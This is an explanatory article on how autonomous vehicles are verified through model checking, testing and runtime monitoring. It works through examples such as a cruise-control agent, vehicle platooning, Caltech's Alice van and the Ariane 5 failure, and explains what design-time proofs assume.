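# Verifying autonomous vehicles before deployment and while they run: what model checking, development testing and runtime monitoring each catch

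## What is checked, and at which moment

An autonomous vehicle decides for itself how to reach the destination or carry out the task that it is given. Verification means checking whether such a system meets a set of requirements. Engineers can do this on a model of the design, on the code and prototypes during development, and on the finished vehicle while it drives. In *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) argue on behalf of a working group of the engineering society IEEE that autonomous systems encounter too many different situations for exhaustive testing to be the main method.

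Even if engineers flawlessly prove a car's decision program correct before release, the car can still go wrong on the road, because the proof covers only one part of the car and one kind of statement. The camera could miss a cyclist, and the program would then make the right choice for an empty lane. The brakes could be weaker than the designers expected. A driver could do something that the engineers assumed in their proof no driver would do. The program could also follow its specification exactly when the specification itself is bad.

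### The parts of the vehicle

Leahy and colleagues use the rule "if you see a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away" to show that a single requirement involves several parts of the system. The car has to perceive the pedestrian in a stream of sensor signals, decide what to do, and execute the decision. Engineers describe each step in different terms, so a result about one step is hard to apply to the next.

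The chain starts with the sensors. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the American robotaxi company's account of its own engineering, describes what each type contributes. Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, captures the three-dimensional shape of the scene. Cameras read street signs and the colours of traffic lights. Radar tracks velocity and keeps working in heavy rain, fog and dust. Perception software combines these signals into a description of the surroundings, such as a cyclist ahead on the right or a red light at the junction. The agent, the part of the system that makes decisions, uses this description to choose a manoeuvre. A motion controller turns the manoeuvre into a stream of steering, throttle and brake commands for the actuators, the hardware that turns the wheels and applies the brakes.

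The European Union's rules for automated driving, published on EUR-Lex, divide the chain in a slightly different place. The "tactical function" covers perceiving the surroundings as well as planning, deciding and executing manoeuvres. The "operational function" is the real-time control of motion, including the small corrections that keep a car in its lane.

The key point for verification is the interface between perception and the agent, because measurements become true-or-false facts there. Louise Dennis explains in *Verifying Autonomous Systems* that a decision-making agent of the kind her group at Manchester builds rarely acts on exact sensor values. It relies on other software to raise an on/off alert when a value crosses a threshold. For example, a lidar distance of 18.3 metres might become the fact "obstacle ahead". Dennis calls such facts environmental predicates. Ferrando, Dennis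 and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*, call the software that produces them an abstraction engine.

The conversion discards a lot of information, which makes a proof feasible. Dennis gives a minimal example of an agent with two facts, "obstacle" and "path", and two rules, one to stop for an obstacle and one to follow a path. Two facts allow only four combinations, so a checker can try them all. If the programmer has given the rules the wrong priority, the mistake appears in only one combination, when the car detects both an obstacle and a path and follows the path. Dennis reports that the method typically finds mistakes of this kind, where nobody properly specified what should happen when several things occur at once.

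The property in that example is that whenever the agent believes there is an obstacle, it tries to stop. A belief here is an entry in the program's store of facts, and it can be false. "Tries" means that the agent sends a command, which the brakes may fail to carry out. Checks of this type assume that the sensors are right, as Luckcuck (2021) points out in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, so they do not cover a case where the camera misses a cyclist.

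Commercial cars fit this description less neatly. Waymo has moved from many specialised modules to a few large learned models. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one network component that fuses camera, lidar and radar data, and another that predicts what other road users will do and generates possible trajectories for the car. This design has no short list of rules in which to look for a wrong priority. However, Waymo keeps explicit representations of objects and road features alongside the network's internal numerical codes, partly so that software can check the car's plans while it drives. A separate onboard layer verifies each trajectory. Checks can therefore still answer yes-or-no questions about such a car, such as "does this trajectory cross a red light?", but they test the output of its decision-making more than its reasoning.

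### Properties and traces

A trace is the sequence of events or states recorded in one run of a system. A property is a precise statement about behaviour that is either true or false of a run, for example "the car never enters a closed lane". *Defining Liveness* (1985) gives the standard mathematical treatment. Alpern and Schneider model a run as an infinite sequence of states, σ = s₀s₁s₂…, and if a program stops, they repeat its last state forever. A property P is a set of such sequences, and a program has the property if every sequence it can produce belongs to the set.

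Some properties state that something bad never happens. "The car never crosses the stop line on red" is one of these safety properties. Alpern and Schneider's definition turns on the idea that the bad thing, once it has happened, is beyond repair. With σᵢ for the first i states of σ, and β for any infinite continuation, P is a safety property if for every run σ

σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃i ∀β: σᵢβ ∉ P

If a run breaks the property, it has done so by an identifiable point, and nothing the car does afterwards can undo the violation. A recording that ends one second after the car crosses the line is enough to show that the run broke the property.

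A liveness property states that something good eventually happens, such as "after stopping for an obstacle, the car eventually moves off again". Here the definition runs the other way. For every finite beginning α there must be some continuation that satisfies the property:

∀α ∃β: αβ ∈ P

A car that has stood still for an hour has not broken this property, since it might move off in the next minute. No finite trace can show that a liveness property is broken, and a real car produces only finite traces. With a deadline, the requirement becomes a safety property by the definition above, because a recording of sixty-one seconds can refute "the car moves off within sixty seconds of the road clearing".

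Many ordinary requirements combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, if "the car waits at the line until the light turns green" is taken to mean that the light will turn green, it splits into "the car does not leave before green" (safety) and "the light eventually turns green" (liveness). The car's engineers can do nothing to make the second part true, because it is about the traffic light.

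A monitor is a program that reads a trace and gives a verdict on a property. Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, stress that a monitor only ever reads the beginning of a run, so it needs a verdict for "still undecided" as well as "holds" and "broken". They also distinguish between errors, faults and failures. An error is a human mistake, like the programmer's wrong priority in Dennis's example. It produces a fault, which is a departure from the behaviour or state that the designers expected. A failure is an observable departure from the required behaviour, and a fault need not lead to one. A car with the wrong priority could drive for months without failing if it never met an obstacle on its path.

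### Meeting the specification, and having the right one

Luckcuck repeats the software engineer Barry Boehm's old distinction between verification and validation. In verification, developers ask "Am I building the product right?" In validation, they ask "Am I building the right product?" If the specification requires the car to stop for every object in its lane, a car that brakes hard on a motorway for a drifting plastic bag passes verification. It arguably fails validation, because braking like that could endanger people in the car behind.

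What people want from a car is hard to write as a property that can be checked. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a requirement of less than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. Confirming that rate directly would mean putting unverified cars on the road for a long time. Engineers therefore derive narrower requirements for the sensors, actuators and control system that together should achieve the accident rate. A proof normally concerns one of these narrower requirements. Showing that together they satisfy the original requirement is a separate problem, which Leahy and colleagues list among those that still need research.

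The same group uses a car industry term, "operational design domain", to describe the limits of such claims. It means the conditions in which a vehicle is meant to drive itself, such as the type of road, the weather and the time of day. The accident figure above applies to highways in daylight, and a car that met it could still be dangerous in a city at night.

### Three moments of checking

Design-time verification checks a model of the system before anyone builds or deploys it. Development-time verification checks the real code and prototypes, mostly on cases that engineers have chosen. Runtime verification checks the real vehicle during its current run.

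Model checking, the most common design-time method, automatically searches every reachable state of a model, but Leucker and Schallhart note that the implementation may behave slightly differently from the model. Tests run the implementation itself, but only on a limited set of inputs. Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's 1969 remark: "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". A runtime monitor needs no model of the vehicle and no chosen test cases, but it checks only what happens while the vehicle runs. *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (2024) describes monitoring as providing exact information about the running system but limited coverage.

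Azaiez and colleagues surveyed 181 papers on autonomous robots from 2007 to 2024 and counted 130 uses of model checking and 24 of runtime verification, although the use of runtime verification has grown substantially since 2013. Regulators put more weight on the later stages. The first global rules for fully automated driving, which a United Nations forum adopted in June 2026, require manufacturers to demonstrate their systems through simulation, track tests and real-world trials, all of which belong to the development stage. After release, manufacturers must monitor performance continuously and report on it, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). This duty is looser than runtime verification in the strict sense, which compares a trace with a formally stated property.

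The stages overlap in places, so what a check examines is a better guide to its strengths than when it is run. The model checker that Dennis and Ferrando use runs on the agent's actual program, and only the world around the program is a model. A simulator also puts real code in an artificial world, but it tests selected situations, while the model checker tests all of them. Engineers can use monitors before and after release, since they can attach one to a prototype on a test track as easily as to a car in service.

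Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, who work on inspection robots for nuclear sites, divide a system's life into design-time, runtime and "evolution-time" in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025). Evolution-time follows a software update, a new feature or a reconfiguration, when engineers must work out which earlier results still hold. Including this stage is sensible for cars that receive new software after sale, because the original proof covered only the old program.

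### A cruise control with four inputs

Ferrando and colleagues describe an intelligent cruise control that is simple enough to follow through all three stages. Its agent receives four true-or-false facts from the abstraction engine, so there are sixteen possible combinations each time the agent senses its surroundings.

The agent has beliefs, a goal and plans. Its beliefs are the four facts plus two notes about its own actions, "accelerating" and "braking". Its goal is to be at the speed limit. Each plan has an event that triggers it, a condition on the agent's beliefs, and a list of things to do. The main plan applies while the agent has its goal. Under this plan, the agent accelerates if it believes that accelerating is safe, that the driver is touching neither pedal, and that the car is not already accelerating or at the limit. To accelerate, it deletes any "braking" note, adds an "accelerating"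 note, and sends the command to accelerate. If the road is unsafe or the driver is using a pedal, it waits. The remaining plans respond to changes in the inputs.

| Input | Meaning | Response to a change |
|---|---|---|
| safe | It is safe to accelerate | If this stops being true, the agent brakes, unless the driver or the agent is braking already |
| at speed limit | The car has reached its speed limit | The agent holds the speed if it is safe and the driver is using neither pedal; if the car drops below the limit, the goal returns |
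| driver brakes | The driver is pressing the brake | The agent brakes, unless it is braking already |
| driver accelerates | The driver is pressing the accelerator | The agent accelerates if it is safe, the driver is not also braking, and it is not accelerating already |

The last row lets the software override the driver, since pressing the accelerator does not make the car accelerate unless the agent believes it is safe. The same row means that the brake takes priority when the driver presses both pedals, because the accelerator plan's condition fails while the brake plan's condition can still hold.

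A less careful programmer might not have handled a driver accelerating and braking at once. Ferrando and colleagues ask what would follow if the cruise control crashed in that case. If engineers assumed that no driver does this and left the combination out of the model checker's inputs, the proof would succeed, but the system would crash the first time a real driver pressed both pedals.

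## Model checking before deployment

Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States and, independently, Joseph Sifakis in France developed model checking in the early 1980s, when proving a program correct still meant writing the proof by hand. In *Model Checking*, written for their 2007 Turing Award, they recall that a very short program could need a proof many pages long. With model checking, engineers write down a model and a property, and a program checks whether the model satisfies the property.

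### States, transitions and properties

A state is a snapshot of everything the model represents at one moment. For the cruise control with four inputs, a state holds the values of those inputs, the agent's notes and goal, and the point the agent has reached in its current plan. A transition is a possible step from one state to the next. Many states have several transitions out of them, because the agent does not control what the driver does next or what happens on the road. If an engineer drew each state as a dot and each transition as an arrow, every possible run of the system would be a path along the arrows.

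Engineers often write the property in linear temporal logic, which adds a few operators about time to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if". "Always p", written □p, means that p holds now and at every later point of the run. "Eventually p", written ◇p, means that p holds now or at some later point. The safety property "the car never enters a closed lane" becomes

□¬(in closed lane)

and the liveness property "whenever the car has stopped, it eventually moves off again" becomes

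□(stopped → ◇moving)

A model satisfies such a formula only if every path through the graph does.

Dennis and her group use a version of this logic with extra operators for what goes on inside an agent, including B for its beliefs and A for its actions. The rule that an agent tries to stop whenever it believes there is an obstacle could be written as □(B obstacle → ◇A stop). This formula sets no deadline, so an agent that sends the stop command a minute too late still satisfies it. Properties with deadlines need a model that includes clocks.

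### The search and the counterexample

For a safety property, the checker first tests whether the bad thing is true in any of the starting states. It then follows every transition to the states one step away, tests those, and continues outwards, skipping any state it has already visited. The search must end because the model has a finite number of states. If it ends without finding a bad state, no run of the model can reach one, however long the run.

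If the search finds a bad state, the checker prints the path that led there, called a counterexample. The engineer can see from it which events, in which order, produce the failure. Clarke says some people use model checkers for this feature alone.

No finite trace can show that a liveness property is broken, but a model checker can find a violation when the model has a finite number of states. An infinite run through such a model must revisit a state, so if the required event can fail to happen forever, the graph contains a loop in which it never happens. The checker searches for such a loop and gives as its counterexample a path into the loop, followed by the loop itself. An engineer can see from the loop that a stationary car could stay still forever, which watching the car for any length of time could not show.

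According to Clarke and colleagues, the time needed to check a linear temporal logic formula grows linearly with the size of the model but exponentially with the length of the formula. Formulas are usually short, so in practice the difficulty comes from the size of the model.

### An obstacle on the path

Dennis's agent has one plan to stop for an obstacle and another to follow a path. The table shows all four cases, first with the correct priority and then with the wrong one.

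| Obstacle? | Path? | Stopping has priority | Path-following has priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Neither plan applies | Neither plan applies |
| Yes | No | Stops | Stops |
| No | Yes | Follows the path | Follows the path |
| Yes | Yes | Stops | Follows the path towards the obstacle |

A tester who tried an obstacle alone and then a path alone would pass both versions of the program. In the last row, if both facts stay true, the version with the wrong priority keeps following the path and never sends a stop command, so the model contains a loop that violates the formula above.

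A tester could check four cases by hand in a few minutes, without a model checker. The same kind of mistake is much harder to see in an agent with dozens of plans and a dozen inputs that change between steps.

### State explosion

With sixteen input combinations at each step, the cruise control can receive 16⁵ = 1,048,576 input sequences over five steps. Assuming that the driver never presses both pedals at once rules out four combinations, and the remaining twelve give 12⁵ = 248,832 sequences, less than a quarter as many. A structured environment model includes an assumption like this.

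A checker explores each state only once, so when many sequences lead to the same state, it does not have to go through each sequence separately. Dennis reports that checking one property of the cruise control against all sixteen combinations explored 4,906 states and took 32 minutes. The number of states can still grow very quickly. Every extra yes-or-no input doubles the number of combinations, so twenty inputs allow 1,048,576 in a single step. Adding vehicles increases the number even faster. If one vehicle has m states, n vehicles running side by side can have up to mⁿ combined states, so four vehicles with a thousand states each could have a trillion. Emerson considers listing states one by one adequate for systems with about a million.

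This growth is known as state explosion, and Clarke describes spending 27 years of his career trying to overcome it. One big advance came in 1987, when Kenneth McMillan realised that a checker could store a compact formula describing a whole set of states instead of listing them. Another method uses symmetry. If several components are interchangeable, the checker can treat states that differ only by swapping those components as a single state. The most important method is abstraction, which leaves out of the model whatever should not matter to the property. These methods do not remove the problem entirely, since theory shows that the worst cases stay hard.

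Choosing the abstraction takes judgement. In *Verification of Decision Making Software in an Autonomous Vehicle*, Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2019) applied model checking and two other formal methods to software under development at Zenuity, a Swedish driving-software company. Earlier formal verification of a small part of the company's software had found that it broke a few basic requirements. Selvaraj and colleagues found it hard to choose the right level of detail for the models and properties, and concluded that proving such software correct takes more than one method.

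### Checking the agent's own code

Dennis's group uses program model checking, which runs the search on the agent's actual code. Their tool, AJPF, extends Java PathFinder, a model checker for Java programs. AJPF executes the agent's code and branches wherever the outside world could supply different inputs, trying each one.

Fernandes, Custodio and Alves (2017), in *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle*, used AJPF to verify the plans of a driving agent that navigates, avoids obstacles and chooses which obstacle to hit when a crash is unavoidable. They stress that they did not aim to evaluate a real-world application.

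Model checking real code is slow. The 32-minute check of the cruise control explored only two or three states a second. Java PathFinder is already slow, and Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, report that AJPF is at least ten times slower. Their study also shows what engineers can do when a system is too large for such a tool.

### A platoon of cars

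In a platoon, a professional driver drives the first vehicle and the others follow it automatically at short distances. Vehicles can join and leave on the move, and an agent in each one exchanges messages with an agent in the leader. Joining in the middle goes as follows:

- The newcomer sends the leader a request naming its position, for example in front of car X.
- If the platoon has room for another vehicle, the leader tells car X to drop back. Once car X reports a gap of about 17 metres, the leader sends the newcomer its agreement.
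- The newcomer's driver changes lane by hand. Its automatic speed control then switches on and closes up to the car in front.
- Within 20 metres of that car, the automatic steering switches on and the newcomer reports to the leader.
- The leader tells car X to close the gap to the normal distance of about 5 metres, and then confirms that the newcomer has joined.

Some requirements concern one agent. For example, a vehicle must never start changing lane unless it believes the leader has agreed. Others concern several vehicles, such as the rule that car X must already have made room when a newcomer receives the agreement. Each manoeuvre also has a time limit.

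AJPF could handle only the first kind. Checking a single agent took around 12 hours, so checking several together was infeasible, and the tool could not represent time. Kamali and colleagues therefore built a second, simpler model of the platoon for Uppaal, a checker for timed automata. A timed automaton is a state graph with clocks, so a transition can have a condition such as "changing lane takes between 15 and 25 seconds". They reduced each agent to a simple automaton that sends and receives the right messages but leaves out the beliefs and plans behind them. Uppaal checked a leader and three followers in under three seconds.

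Kamali and colleagues proved a theorem that lets the results be combined. They checked each agent's code in an environment that permits everything the real vehicle and radio link could do, and more. For instance, they loosened "a reply arrives within three seconds" to "a reply arrives eventually". Code that is safe under the looser rule is also safe under the stricter one. They then checked the timing on the whole platoon with the simplified agents. Together the two results cover the full system under two conditions. No requirement may mix time with beliefs, as "the agent believes within five seconds that it has joined" would, and the agents' computing must take no significant time.

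Model checking in Uppaal showed that a vehicle takes 50 to 90 seconds to join and 30 to 50 seconds to leave. These figures depend on the durations that engineers supplied for each manoeuvre, and an exhaustive search does not detect errors in those durations. The durations printed in the paper would allow a vehicle to join in 30 to 70 seconds, so the model presumably used a longer time for opening and closing a gap than the paper gives.

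The study has other limits. Kamali and colleagues wrote the Uppaal model by hand, although they checked the agent's code against formulas describing the model's behaviour. They left the steering and speed controllers to conventional engineering analysis, and assumed that the leader handles one request at a time. More seriously, the verified program has no procedures for coping with delayed messages or for dissolving the platoon when the delay is too long. Adding these made the agent so large that AJPF could not verify any property, so state explosion limited what the verified software could do.

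### Models with probabilities

Ordinary model checking determines only whether a system meets a requirement, and for some requirements, learning that it doesn't is not very informative. For example, there is always some chance that a robot's battery will run out before the end of a mission, so "the robot always finishes" is false. It is more useful to know how often the robot fails.

Probabilistic model checkers such as PRISM work on graphs in which every transition has a probability. Abeywickrama and colleagues used PRISM to model a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store and measures the radiation at each. The robot slows down if a reading passes one threshold, and stops and waits to be retrieved if it passes a higher one. A low battery ends the mission.

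To find the probability of finishing, a checker assigns each state s a number p(s). The number is 1 in states where the mission is complete, and 0 in states from which the robot can no longer complete it. Everywhere else it is the average over the possible next states, weighted by how likely each one is:

p(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · p(s′)

Here P(s, s′) is the probability of stepping from s to s′. Solving these equations gives the answer for every state at once. For example, if the only danger were a 2% chance of a halt at each of the four points, the robot would finish with probability 0.98⁴, or about 92%. The calculation covers every path through the model, but it relies on the 2% supplied as an input. If the true figure is 5%, the probability of finishing falls to about 81%.

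### Continuous motion

The models described so far have a finite number of states, but a moving car passes through infinitely many because its position and speed vary continuously. Engineers can divide the road into cells or reduce speed to "slow" and "fast", but some faults depend on the exact motion. For these, the usual alternative is theorem proving, in which a person constructs a mathematical proof with software that checks or partly automates the steps. Like model checking, it covers every behaviour of the model, but it can also handle models with infinitely many states. Wongpiromsarn (2010), in *Formal Methods for Design and Verification of Embedded Control Systems*, notes that theorem proving needs skilled people, while model checking is fully automatic. This probably helps explain why Azaiez and colleagues found only 18 uses of theorem proving in their survey, far fewer than of model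 checking.

Such proofs often rest on an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that no movement or decision can make false. If "the car is within one metre of its planned path" is an invariant, the car will always stay within a metre of that path, and this can be proved without calculating the car's exact route. Foster, Gleirscher and Calinescu (2020), in *Towards Deductive Verification of Control Algorithms for Autonomous Marine Vehicles*, used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove invariants for a vessel whose controller switches between several modes. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies another prover to a car controlled by a neural network.

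### Two faults in a driverless van

The California Institute of Technology entered a converted Ford van called Alice in the 2007 Urban Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles organised by the American defence research agency DARPA. Alice ran about 25 programs at once. Formal analysis of the van produced two results, one from a model checker and one from a proof about continuous motion.

The model checker examined the software that passed commands to the brakes, throttle and gears. This software also received DARPA's remote emergency-stop signal, which could order the van to run, pause or shut down for good. Wongpiromsarn used the checker SPIN to test requirements such as this one:

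□((pause ordered ∧ not shut down) → ◇paused)

Model checking an early version showed that the van could fail to stop after a pause order. The software read only the latest order, once at the start of each cycle. If a pause order arrived mid-cycle and a run order followed immediately, the software would read only the run order. The team changed the program to queue all orders and process them one by one. A tester on a track would have found this fault only by sending both orders within a single cycle.

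The second fault appeared at the qualifying event, when Alice had to turn left while merging into live traffic. Alice got stuck at the corner of a sharp turn and stuttered in the middle of the intersection, almost causing a collision. Wongpiromsarn, Mitra and colleagues (2012) report in *Verification of Periodically Controlled Hybrid Systems* that the team had not seen this behaviour in thousands of hours of simulation and over three hundred miles of field tests.

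Three parts of the software had interacted badly. The planner produced a path with a sharp left turn. The motion controller, which limited steering at low speed to protect the steering system, could not follow the path closely, so the van drifted away from it. A separate obstacle-avoidance program braked whenever the van got too far from its path. The van repeatedly tried to accelerate, drifted and braked.

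Wongpiromsarn and colleagues then analysed the controller and the van's motion mathematically. They looked for an invariant that limited the van's distance from its path and its heading error, and that required a minimum speed because the van could not steer properly below it. To prove the invariant, they showed that at the edge of the set of states within these limits, the van's motion always leads back inside, or that the controller acts again before the van can reach the edge. They also proved that both errors shrink as the van drives along a straight stretch. A long straight can therefore end in a sharper turn than a short one, and the proof gives a condition on the lengths and angles of any path that the van can follow safely.

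The calculation showed a trade-off the team had not quantified. A looser invariant allows sharper turns, but then the van must not brake at low speeds. Alice's settings allowed both sharp turns and low-speed braking. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues concluded that the fault lay in an unfortunate choice of parameters, not an inherent flaw in the design. In simulation, the van made a sharp left turn without trouble when the path met their condition and stuttered again when the path did not.

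This is good evidence that exhaustive analysis can explain a fault that extensive testing had missed. It is weaker evidence that the analysis would have found the fault in advance, because the team had already seen the failure and knew which interaction to model. The emergency-stop result is a better example of discovery, although nothing in the thesis suggests that extensive testing had missed it.

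### Where exhaustive search does best

Model checking has the clearest advantage over testing when a fault appears only under a rare combination of inputs. Suppose a driving agent has twenty yes-or-no inputs and fails on exactly one of their 1,048,576 combinations. A team that tests 10,000 different combinations chosen at random has about a 1% chance of finding the failure, whereas a model checker that completes its search is certain to find it. Mistakes in how an agent prioritizes its plans are often faults of this type, since they matter only when two plans apply at once.

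Model checking can catch a fault only if the model can express the combination of conditions that causes it. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) describes a fault at a roundabout that occurred only when another vehicle was in a particular, subtle position relative to the automated one. A model that records only "vehicle entering" could not distinguish that position from any other. The testers found the fault by driving the automated vehicle through interactive traffic.

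Model checkers are also good at finding deadlocks, in which every participant waits for another. If four driverless cars arrive at a crossroads at the same moment, and each has a rule to give way to the car on its right, all four will wait forever. Each car might pass every test with three or fewer cars present, but a checker that models all four would reach the deadlock within a few steps.

Errors in protocols between vehicles are similar, because the order of events can cause a fault even when every vehicle follows its own rules. In the platoon, the leader waits only a limited time for a newcomer to report that it has joined, and then orders the gap closed. If the newcomer's driver is slow and starts to change lane just as that order goes out, the car behind moves into the space the newcomer is entering. A test team would have to think of this timing and stage it, but a model checker reaches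 it during its normal search if the model allows for slow drivers.

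## What a design-time proof takes for granted

When a model checker completes its search without finding a violation, it has proved that the modelled system satisfies the property in the modelled environment. Engineers need separate reasons to believe that the result also holds for the real vehicle on the real road, and that satisfying the property avoids the harm people are worried about.

Alpern and Schneider's idea of a property as a set of runs gives a compact way to write down what is missing. Let R be all the runs that the real vehicle can produce on real roads, M all the runs that the modelled system can produce in the modelled environment, P the runs that satisfy the property, and H the runs in which nobody comes to harm. The vehicle is safe if R lies inside H, and a proof can support that conclusion through a chain of inclusions:

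R ⊆ M ⊆ P ⊆ H

A model checker establishes only the middle link, M ⊆ P. The rest of the chain depends on three conditions:

- The real system does nothing that its model cannot do.
- The real world does nothing that the environment model rules out.
- The property captures the harm that people care about.

The conditions on the system and the world together give R ⊆ M, and the condition on the property gives P ⊆ H.

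A model can safely allow more behaviour than the vehicle ever shows, as in the platoon study by Kamali and colleagues. If the model allows too little, the vehicle may do something the proof doesn't cover. Mitsch and Platzer, in *ModelPlex* (2014), call a system that does this "potentially unsafe", because its safety proof no longer applies. Harm doesn't necessarily follow. For example, a driver who presses both pedals at once breaks a common assumption about cruise control, but the car may not crash.

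### When the vehicle departs from its model

A hand-written model sometimes differs from the code. Program model checking avoids this problem for the agent by checking its code directly, but the proof still doesn't cover perception, motion control or hardware.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, are explicit about this limit. They replace the requirement that nothing bad ever happens, □¬bad, with a requirement about what the agent believes, □B¬bad. For an early version of the cruise control they proved

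□(A accelerate → B safe)

which means that the agent accelerates only when it believes it is a safe distance from the car in front. They assume that other software calculates "safe" correctly. If the radar loses the car in front and "safe" stays true, the agent may accelerate towards that car, and the theorem will still be true.

Calculating whether a gap is safe also requires correct facts about the hardware. The formula in that study includes the car's braking distance, v²/2b, where v is its speed and b is the minimum deceleration its brakes deliver. At 30 metres per second (about 67 mph), brakes that deliver 6 m/s² stop the car in 75 metres. If worn brakes deliver only 4 m/s², the car needs 112.5 metres, and a gap the software calculates as safe could be almost 40 metres too short.

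Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, analysed a similar formula for following distance. They found that the required distance depends on the state of the vehicle, the shape of the road and the surrounding conditions, which can change while the car is braking. Designing for the worst case can make a car far more cautious, and in some situations no guarantee is possible.

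Researchers often leave assumptions about sensors unstated. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on computer-controlled physical systems and labelled them by subject. Modelling accounted for 53.8% of the labels, and sensing and perception for only 8.5%. Some papers fold perception into a larger model, so the count probably misses a few perception assumptions. Li and colleagues also found these assumptions less common behind safety guarantees than behind performance guarantees, although a safety guarantee can obviously fail if the vehicle misses an obstacle.

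A software update can also make a vehicle differ from its model. In the method of Dennis and colleagues, engineers who change the agent return to the first step, describing the agent and its inputs, before they check it again. Even a small edit can make a proved property false, as happened in an experiment with the cruise control.

### Unstructured and structured environment models

Engineers do not design the drivers, pedestrians and weather that a car will meet, so they have to decide what to assume about them. Dennis prefers to assume as little as possible. An unstructured environment model lets any combination of inputs occur at any time, whatever the agent has just done. For example, the agent can brake repeatedly while its inputs still show the car at its speed limit. A proof in such a model holds for every kind of driver, but covering so many combinations takes a lot of computation.

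A structured environment model rules out some inputs. *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018) assumes that the driver never presses both pedals at once and accelerates only when it is safe. These assumptions leave ten of the sixteen input combinations. The paper checks, roughly, that a car which stops believing it is safe will eventually brake or regain that belief. The check needed 1,677 states and about 8 minutes, roughly a third of the states and a quarter of the time needed with the unstructured model.

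Ferrando and colleagues then edited the program so that the driver could override it. The new version let the driver accelerate in unsafe conditions and did not brake to counteract this. The property was false in the unstructured model, because a driver who keeps accelerating can prevent the car from ever braking. It was still true in the structured model, because that model contains no such driver. When they ran the program in a motorway simulator, accelerating in unsafe conditions could cause a crash.

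The assumption that braking and accelerating never occur together could fail for a different reason, because the agent learns about both from sensors. Dennis and colleagues observe that a malfunction could make the sensors report both at once, even if no driver ever did both.

The unstructured model exposed a real danger in the experiment with the edited program, but in other cases it makes a useful property false for reasons that engineers would rather set aside. Dennis and colleagues also studied a satellite that directs four others into a line. They wanted to prove that the leader eventually believes the line is complete, but if any input can occur at any time, the other satellites' replies may never arrive. The proof therefore needed the assumption that every satellite that receives a position eventually reports that it is holding it. They wrote this assumption into the formula, where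 readers can see it, rather than in the code of the environment model.

A proof that a self-driving car is safe in traffic has to assume limits on how badly other road users will behave. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) defines an action as absolutely safe if no accident can follow it. A car surrounded by others cannot meet that standard, because any of them could swerve into it, and avoiding all such situations "amounts to staying in the parking lot". The paper therefore makes "reasonable" assumptions about the worst that other road users will do. A proof based on these assumptions does not cover situations in which someone behaves worse.

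Even an unstructured model assumes that its list of inputs is complete. Dennis and colleagues compile the list from the code of the abstraction engine and the other agents, and they point out that this omits unknown agents and corrupted messages. The list also omits anything the abstraction engine does not distinguish. The cruise control has no input for ice, so a checker can try all sixteen combinations of inputs without considering an icy road, unless the software that calculates "safe" accounts for ice.

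A proof can also depend on an assumption about when inputs arrive. In the tool that Ferrando and colleagues used, the environment model supplies new inputs only when the agent acts or sleeps, but on a real road a pedestrian can step out between those moments.

An environment model may also fit one place and not another. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) proposes a statistical check for this. Engineers record runs of the system in a new environment, use them to update an estimate of its behaviour there, and calculate how confident they can be that this behaviour falls within the verified model. The result depends on how well the recorded runs represent the new environment. Engineers can also turn the environment model into a monitor that checks its assumptions while the vehicle drives.

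### When the property leaves out the harm

An accurate model gives little protection if the property is too weak. Written out in full, the property from the cruise control experiment is

□(B safe → □◇(B safe ∨ B braking))

The formula sets no deadline for braking and does not rule out a collision. A car that noticed a danger, waited ten seconds, hit the vehicle in front and then braked would satisfy it. Ferrando and colleagues chose the property to compare environment models, and it works well for that purpose, but proving it does not show that the car is safe.

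What people want from a vehicle can also change after engineers finish the proof. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists experience from deployment, new laws and changing social views as reasons to revisit the properties. In that case the theorem is still true, but it no longer covers everything people count as harm.

Two well-documented failures help distinguish these conditions. Nobody had model checked either vehicle, but the failures illustrate the kinds of assumption a proof could have relied on.

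### Ariane 5 and the limit on horizontal velocity

On 4 June 1996, the Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 37 seconds into its first flight, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the cause to software reused from the Ariane 4.

The software ran in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. One routine aligned this system before lift-off. It had no use in flight, but it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off because of a requirement kept from Ariane 4, where this made it easier to restart an interrupted countdown. The routine converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. Ariane 5 reached much higher horizontal velocities early in flight than Ariane 4 did, so the number became too large and the conversion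 failed.

Engineers had looked for errors of this kind and identified seven variables that could cause one. They protected four and left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that the values either had a physical limit or stayed well within a safe margin. This reasoning was wrong for the horizontal variable. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements.

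The rocket's motion is part of the inertial unit's environment. If engineers had verified the routine in a structured model of only Ariane 4 trajectories, the proof could have succeeded without applying to Ariane 5. A model that allowed any velocity would have exposed the overflow.

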